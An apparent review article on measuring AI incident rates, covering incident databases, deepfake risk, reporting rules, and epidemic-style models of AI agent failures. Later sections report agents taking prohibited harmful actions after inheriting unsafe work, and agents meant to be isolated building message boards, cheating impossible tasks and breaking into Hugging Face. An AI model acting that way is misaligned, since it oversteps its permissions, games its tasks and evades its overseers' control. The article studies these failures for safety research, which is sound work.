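Most of the mismatch came from months without any media-reported incidents. The paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision every month, so the phases could not match in those 46. They matched in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. The media record may contain a little information about the phase.

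The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the database because the two sources cover different cars, which explains some of the disagreement. The database's incidents come from several jurisdictions and include Teslas under human supervision, while California's reports cover only companies testing in the state.

The robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in California. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the average risk score for self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database rose over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage. Their pipeline did not correct for media attention to self-driving cars because they had judged such surges too brief to matter.

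Abraham and colleagues concluded that their pipeline and all similar ones that rely on a model are inadequate for determining risk. Their conclusion is credible because co-author Sean McGregor heads the organisation behind the database.

They propose that experts should decide the phase, using the model as one input. To show how this might work, they read the media reports themselves and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. These are sensible choices, but they mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was. The researchers also already knew the official collision data, so a proper test would give the media reports to experts who had not seen it.

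### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can star projects they like, as a substitute for exposure. They added up the stars of eight deepfake tools and halved the weight of each star every 24 months. But a star shows that someone is interested in a tool, not that they use it, and commercial services that keep their code private have no stars.

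The database contained 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. After the corrections, the pipeline found a lasting upward shift in March 2022, which Abraham and colleagues link to the release of high-quality tools such as Roop. But ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Roop's GitHub repository to 28 May 2023, 14 months after the shift, so Roop cannot have caused it.

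The uncorrected counts stayed near zero through 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. Abraham and colleagues take the earlier date as a sign that the corrections revealed a rise in risk before it was visible in the raw data. The earlier date could also be a product of the method, because it depends on the settings. One robustness check put the shift in September 2021, although it apparently used the same settings as the main analysis. Two others put it in February 2022. A version that allowed more shifts put the start of the high-risk period in January 2023. A quiet period followed by a busier one appeared in all these checks.

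The label is uncertain too. Abraham and colleagues call deepfakes "endemic and unmitigated" from March 2022 onwards, but their own six-phase rules gave "endemic and mitigated". They overrode the rules because they had found no intervention that reduced the risk for long. That is reasonable, but a regulator would respond very differently to the two labels.

Such statements can also influence the data. Early in 2026, a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported the post as a study. Articles like this may prompt people to submit more deepfake incidents, which would create a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing.

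### A forecast of 6 to 11 times as many incidents

The winning team in a 2025 AI forecasting hackathon predicted that incidents would increase 6- to 11-fold by 2030. It used annual totals from the AI Incident Database without correcting for exposure or media attention.

The model was a Poisson regression, which fits a growth curve to counts. It allowed the trend to change in 2021 and gave recent years more weight. It predicted 1,902 incidents for 2030, with a 90 per cent range of about 1,250 to 2,500. That range is a 6- to 11-fold increase on the 2024 total of 215 incidents, or about a four- to eightfold increase on the model's forecast of 302 for 2025.

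The team tested the model by forecasting three past years, using only data from before each one. The model predicted 91, 120 and 204 incidents for 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the actual totals were 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple extrapolation of recent growth. But the extrapolation was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage came entirely from 2024.

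Three forecasts for one year ahead are weak evidence about a forecast for five years ahead. The team also adjusted the width of the ranges until all three results fell inside them, so the tests cannot show that the ranges are well calibrated.

The forecast has nevertheless been roughly accurate. The database's numbering grew by 466 in the year to July 2026, compared with forecasts of 302 for 2025 and 438 for 2026, although some of the new entries are for older events.

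The forecast is of database entries rather than harm. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had made 4,932. Whether the database reaches 1,902 incidents a year will depend partly on how much time such people have. The hackathon team acknowledged that reports also reflect exposure and reporting habits, but recommended that policy focus on the categories predicted to grow fastest. A category could grow fastest simply because more people use the technology or because journalists find it interesting.

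### Dividing by use

Mengesha and colleagues estimated harm and exposure separately for several kinds of incident. They compared 2024 with 2025 in three of the cases:

| Type of incident | Change in harm | Change in exposure | Harm per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving cars | 1.9 times as many | 3.3 times as many miles | Down about 42% |
| Chatbots failing to discourage self-harm | 1.7 times as many conversations | 3 times as many conversations about self-harm | Down about 44% |
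| Deepfake investment scams | 1.5 times as many complaints of investment fraud | Unknown | Unclassifiable |

The result for cars is fairly reliable. US manufacturers and operators have to report certain crashes to the federal government, and the reports rose from 537 to 1,021. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the miles from Waymo's announcements and its share of the industry, for which they averaged two measures, 49 and 68 per cent. With either figure alone, miles would still have grown faster than crashes, by a factor of 4.1 or 2.4.

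The chatbot result is much weaker because it is not based on counted incidents. OpenAI reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and published test results on how well its models responded. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to all chatbots. They calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the failure rate, so dividing by relevant conversations gives back the failure rate. The 44 per cent fall therefore reflects OpenAI's own assessment of its models.

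Deepfake scams could not be classified because nobody knows how many people scammers approach. Even the number of victims is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that fewer than 5 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or consumer body.

### Which reporting rules would help

California's rules for testing self-driving cars are useful because they require both collisions and miles. Most other rules cover only the incidents:

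| Rule | What companies must report | Usage figures required |
|---|---|---|
| California, self-driving tests | Every collision | Yes, miles driven |
| US federal order on vehicle automation | Certain crashes | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems or the most capable general-purpose models | No |
| California, frontier AI law (SB 53) | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |
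| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | No |

Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents as of May 2026. The two state laws on frontier AI apply to only a handful of developers and do not require the reports to be public. EU authorities do not have to publish or combine the reports they receive. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since that month had postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

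The EU reports should at least be detailed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice under which companies would report the chain of events and a root cause analysis. These details would help investigators understand a particular failure, but not how often such failures occur.

To calculate rates, regulators would need a measure of use suited to each harm. Chatbot companies could report how many conversations concern self-harm and how often independent reviewers judge the replies harmful. Police forces could report how many facial-recognition searches they run and how many lead to wrongful arrests. For AI agents, a first measure could be the number of tasks run. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, warns that without this number its counts cannot show how common failures are.

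Deliberate misuse is harder to measure, because criminals do not report their attempts. AI companies can count the attempts they detect, but Trout and colleagues note that the counts also depend on how much each company invests in detection. Mandatory reporting would still leave gaps. Paeth and colleagues point out that a company may not have kept the logs needed to establish what its system did.

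## AI agent failures modelled as aftershocks and epidemics

Most AI incidents enter a database only after someone has written about them. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results, and its logs record failures as they happen. Researchers have used these logs, and experiments on groups of agents, to study whether one failure leads to another. An error might make further errors more likely in the same agent's work, as a large earthquake sets off aftershocks, or it might spread to other agents, as an infection does.

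### Errors within one agent's work

An agent bases each step on a record of its earlier steps, so a mistake can mislead it for the rest of a session. In one log, a coding agent tried to open a file in the wrong place, although an earlier search had shown where the file was. Three minutes later it reported that part of the software's setup was missing, but it had already inspected the code containing that part. The first error may have contributed to the second, or both may have happened because the agent was struggling with an unfamiliar project.

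In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier errors help to predict later ones. They fitted two models to 85 sessions of coding agents working on five software projects, then tested both on 78 later sessions that contained 52 errors. The baseline model predicted the error rate from the project, the type of AI and the time since the session began. The Hawkes model also included a contribution from each earlier error in the session, and this contribution faded over a few minutes.

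On the timing of errors, the Hawkes model's log-likelihood was 10.0 points higher, with a 90 per cent range of 3.0 to 17.6. A gain of 10.0 means that the model gave the whole test record about 23,000 times the probability that the baseline did. Spread over 52 errors, it is a much more modest factor:

e^(10.0 / 52) ≈ 1.2 per error

The gain also depends on very few sessions. Of the 78, 49 had no errors, 21 had one and eight had two or more. Those eight contained all 23 errors that followed an earlier one. These were the only errors whose timing the history could help to predict. If the whole gain came from them, the factor would be about 1.5 for each.

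Yan and colleagues call the result exploratory. Their error labels are provisional, and they had already tried other versions of the analysis on the same sessions. The published range doesn't account for either of these problems. An earlier test on 26 of the sessions, with 20 errors, gave a gain of only 1.9, with a 95 per cent range of −2.1 to 6.5. The researchers then moved 52 sessions from the training set to the test set. The larger test is more informative, but they designed it after seeing the result of the smaller one.

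A second dataset contained 950 runs in which agents worked on tasks with conflicting goals. In 270 of 9,017 decisions, the agent made a technical error such as calling a tool that did not exist. The Hawkes-type model gained 4.2 points per 1,000 decisions (90 per cent range 1.9 to 7.0), or a factor of about 1.15 per failure. Minutes in the coding logs include time when the agent was idle and could not make an error, so errors would bunch together in the busy minutes even if none led to another. This test ruled out that explanation by measuring time in decisions instead of minutes.

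Both tests considered only one direction of influence. According to the paper's appendix, the error rate in the predictive models is

rate = baseline + max(0, weighted sum of past errors)

The model allows negative individual weights but not a negative total contribution from past errors. If an agent reads an error message and checks its next steps more carefully, its error rate may fall below the baseline for a while, but the model can only represent this as no effect. Olinde and Short's burglary model, by contrast, had a term for the temporary fall in crime after police respond.

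### Could hard tasks explain the clustering?

Errors would also cluster if some tasks were harder than others. Suppose that no error affects any other, but that 6 per cent of sessions involve hard tasks and average 5.2 errors, while the rest average 0.38. Of 78 sessions, about 50 would then have no errors, 19 would have one and 9 would have several. The actual numbers were 49, 21 and 8. The number of errors per session is therefore not evidence that one error triggers another. It also doesn't show that hard tasks were the cause, because it is easy to find two rates that fit after the fact.

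The timing of errors within a session is more informative, because a task that is hard throughout would not by itself make errors follow each other within minutes. However, a hard stretch lasting only a few minutes, such as a failing installation, could produce the same pattern. Yan and colleagues also set the model's memory timescales, 0.8 to 3.2 minutes, before fitting it, so the fit does not show that the effect fades that quickly.

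The baseline for the coding logs had no measure of difficulty. The second dataset's baseline had a term for each task and one for each AI model, which accounts for tasks that are hard for every model but not for a task that is unusually hard for one model. Some failures may also have come from the test environment. For example, every attempt to run a missing program fails. Yan and colleagues list hidden task difficulty as a possible cause of the clustering. A stricter test would give each session its own error rate and check whether the history of errors still improved the predictions.

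Yan and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier steps and found that its accuracy on later steps fell. Task difficulty cannot explain the drop, because the researchers chose where to put the errors. The effect did not appear in the model versions they tested that reason at length before answering. Errors within a session therefore seem to trigger later errors in some models, but the effect may be weak or absent in others.

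### An epidemic account of unsafe behaviour

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) of the Chinese company Tencent propose that unsafe behaviour can spread through a group of agents like a disease. Seeding, which they call accidental mutation, occurs when an agent departs from its instructions without outside influence. Contagion occurs when another agent reads its messages or files and adopts the same plan. Recovery occurs when the affected agent corrects itself, or someone stops or resets it. Only text passes between the agents, and the underlying model does not change.

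Seeding can be very rare for any one decision and still be almost certain in a large group. If one decision in a million goes wrong in this way, agents that make three million decisions have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one seed. Whether it spreads depends on the reproduction number, which in the simplest version is

R₀ = d × q

Here d is the average number of other sessions that receive an affected session's work before it recovers or someone stops it, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the plan. If d is 2 and q is 0.4, R₀ is 0.8 and the average outbreak involves five sessions. If d is 3, R₀ is 1.2, and an outbreak can keep growing until few unaffected agents are left. Making seeds rarer reduces the number of outbreaks but leaves R₀ unchanged.

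Wu and colleagues built 20 simulated tasks in areas such as finance, medical communication and software release to test how readily agents adopt an unsafe plan. Each agent faced every task as ordinary work, as a direct request to do something prohibited, and as unfinished work in which another model was already moving toward the prohibited action. The table shows how often four models did harm.

| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
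|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that almost never causes harm on ordinary tasks may therefore cause it often after contact with another agent's unsafe work. The evidence that inherited work is more dangerous than a direct request is stronger for DeepSeek than for Qwen. For DeepSeek, nine tasks went from harmless to harmful and none went the other way. For Qwen, two became harmful and one became harmless, which could easily be chance.

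The experiment does not measure seeding or R₀. Wu and colleagues counted harmful actions but did not test whether the recipient would have passed the plan on to others. Each model ran each task only once in each form, and they point out that zero harmful runs in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent. A harmless run also does not mean that the agent recovered. When DeepSeek inherited only part of the unsafe work, none of its 60 runs did harm, but none completed the task safely either. It ran out of time in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved.

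Wu and colleagues separately checked whether agents meant to work in isolation could communicate. Under the default settings of one public testing tool, information could pass between two runs, while another tool's defaults prevented this. The researchers set up the exchange themselves, so they showed that a path existed, but not that an agent would find it. They say their results do not demonstrate an autonomous cascade, in which unsafe behaviour spreads from agent to agent without a researcher's help.

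### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

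Many agents can behave alike without copying one another, so this incident may not be an epidemic even though it looks like one. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran the same model, and a flaw in the test made many of their tasks impossible. They also worked from similar instructions and shared a software store. Each agent with an impossible task had a reason to look for a way to cheat, whatever the others were doing. These shared inputs are a common cause, like the persistent danger that can make shootings cluster in one neighbourhood.

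Agents also came up with the idea of a message board independently. They had used one in June, but OpenAI replaced the shared system on 6 July, which erased all the messages. Agents set up a new board less than a day after the tests restarted. About five hours later, another agent, unaware of that board, founded what became the main one. Unlike measles, which can return to an island after the last case only if someone brings it back, this behaviour could reappear without one agent passing it to another.

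The best evidence of contagion comes from 11 July. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a method that worked. After another agent reproduced it and posted the result, the share rose to more than 90 per cent. METR could read the agents' written reasoning, which is far more informative than dates alone. One agent cited the confirmed method as its reason for dropping its previous project and joining the attack.

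Each explanation seems to account for a different part of the incident. Shared inputs and independent discovery explain why so many agents tried to cheat and why message boards kept reappearing. Contagion better explains the sudden turn to Hugging Face, although hundreds of agents read the same board, which is closer to a broadcast than to a chain of infections. Some agents also acted as coordinators and gave others different jobs, which has no parallel in the spread of a virus. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

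None of this gives a value for q. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's analysis covers only those that used the board. The figure of more than 90 per cent therefore describes agents that had already joined a collective effort to cheat, and an ordinary agent might have been much less likely to take part. Wu and colleagues treat contagion as one possible explanation of the incident, alongside common inputs and independent discovery.

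A standard epidemic model could also give a wrong explanation for changes in the number of active agents. The number rose on 10 and 11 July partly because OpenAI launched new batches, and it fell early on 12 July because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended them but does not know why. In an SIR model fitted to these numbers, the rise would count as transmission and the fall as recovery.

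### How well epidemic curves fit

Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, compared epidemic models with the behaviour of a simulated crowd. A language model controlled the emotions and expressions of each of 24 simulated people as they fled a building, and one of them started out panicked. Averaged over 20 runs, the share alarmed rose from 5 to 47 per cent within 20 seconds, then fell and settled at about 22 per cent.

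Neither SIR nor SIS, the version without lasting immunity, can reproduce both phases. With constant rates, SIS climbs to a plateau and stays there. A plateau of 47 per cent requires an R₀ of 1.9, and one of 22 per cent requires 1.3. SIR can rise and fall, but it eventually falls to zero. The best-fitting SIS curve had a typical error of 7.6 percentage points, and the best-fitting SIR curve 12.8. To stay near the plateau until the end of the run, the SIR curve needed a very low recovery rate, which inflated its R₀ to a meaningless 5.0.

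The rates probably changed because the simulated people's surroundings changed. Alarm fell as the crowd reached a safe assembly area, so they were responding to the danger as well as to each other. In a separate set of evacuation runs, alarm among a person's neighbours predicted a worsening of that person's mood a few seconds later. This relationship disappeared once Durupinar controlled for differences between runs and changes over time.

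Contagion was clearer when nothing else could cause alarm. Durupinar placed a line of people in a long corridor, with four panicked people at one end, and gave them no information about any danger. Alarm spread at roughly one metre per second, reaching 97 per cent of those within 12 metres but only 15 per cent of those farthest away.

On Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, researchers could observe agents that they did not control. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, collected 370,737 posts from its first 12 days and tracked mentions of 47 technical capabilities. They sorted these into benign ones such as programming tools, dual-use ones such as automated trading, and risky ones such as software exploits. They estimated the reproduction number as

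R₀ = 1 / (1 − f)

where f is the share of agents that mentioned a capability in the category, among all agents that mentioned any capability. The results were 2.33 for benign, 3.53 for dual-use and 1.26 for risky capabilities. But this formula gives a value above 1 whenever anyone mentions the subject at all, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge. If a fifth of agents brought up exploits independently and nobody copied anybody, R₀ would still come out at 1.25.

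The same problem undermines the paper's conclusion that the spread resists suppression. The paper says that cutting transmission reduces R₀ proportionally. A 70 per cent cut would then lower the benign R₀ to 0.70 and the risky R₀ to 0.38, so both kinds of spread would die out. But the published values match those obtained by reducing f and recalculating R₀ with the formula, which can never give a result below 1.

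In their other, more useful test, they shuffled the timestamps of the mentions 1,000 times while keeping the record of which agent posted in which community. If mentions spread from one community to another, the real timing should show more of a pattern than the shuffled versions. It did for benign capabilities (p = 0.005) and dual-use ones (p < 0.001), but not for risky ones (p = 0.993). The data therefore show no sign that talk of risky capabilities spread between communities, despite an R₀ above 1.

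A positive result in this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because shuffling destroys every pattern in time, whatever its cause. If a new trading tool appears in the news, many agents may mention it on the same day without reading each other's posts. People also give Moltbook's agents private instructions, so two agents may raise the same subject because their owners had the same idea.

Smaller experiments avoid such outside influences but can produce too little data to test a model. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits a model of spreading errors to networks of five agents over five rounds. Each curve has only five points, one of which sets the model's starting value, and many growth models could match the other four.

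In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) gave a false claim to one of six identical agents, which reported it to its neighbours. With two neighbours, an average of 0.67 accepted the claim, and with five, 1.67 did, which is a third in both cases. But the researchers had told each agent how reliable the report and its own information were, and the agents followed these ratings in all 420 decisions. A third accepted the claim because the ratings favoured the false report for a third of them. The experiment shows that extra links expose more agents to an error, but not how readily agents pick up errors in ordinary work.

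### Copies, updates and resets

People differ in their resistance to a disease, but agents are often copies of the same model. Suppose an unsafe message reaches ten agents and each has a 40 per cent chance of adopting the plan. If they respond independently, the chance that none adopts it is 0.6 per cent. If they are identical copies in identical situations and always respond alike, the chance that none adopts it is 60 per cent, and the chance that all ten do is 40 per cent. Both cases average four adoptions, so R₀ is the same, but the identical copies have either no outbreak or a very large one.

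The harm rates that Wu and colleagues measured do not show which of these cases is closer to reality. A rate of 40 per cent over 20 tasks could mean that a model always does harm in eight tasks and never in the other twelve, or that it does harm 40 per cent of the time in each. Running every task many times would show which it is.

A developer can also update every copy of a model at once, whereas a vaccination campaign takes months. A training run that introduces a bad habit likewise affects all the copies, without any contact between them. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models in the Hugging Face incident had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. An epidemic model that starts with a single case in July would leave out this shared history.

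Flaws can also pass from one model to another through training data. Models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text lose quality and variety, which researchers call model collapse. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) treats datasets and models as two populations that infect each other, as mosquitoes and people do with malaria. Its three R₀ values (1.10, 2.62 and 6.63) come from illustrative scenarios, not measurements. The epidemic model treats each dataset as either infected or clean, but in Wang's experiments with GPT-2 the damage grew with the share of AI-generated text.

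Resetting an agent cures it instantly but gives it no immunity. In the Hugging Face incident, a reset could return an agent's memory to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board, so the agent could pick up the same plan again, even from its own messages. Similarly, cholera can persist in water after patients recover, so treating the patients is not enough.

Because agents can be copied and reset, researchers could also give the same agents the same tasks twice, once with a shared channel and once without, which epidemiologists could not do with people. Any unsafe behaviour that appeared equally often in both runs would have a common cause, and the excess in the connected run would give an estimate of contagion. Wu and colleagues propose similar tests that record what each agent read and what it did next. METR could not repeat the July events in this way because OpenAI had deactivated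 the model behind most of them.
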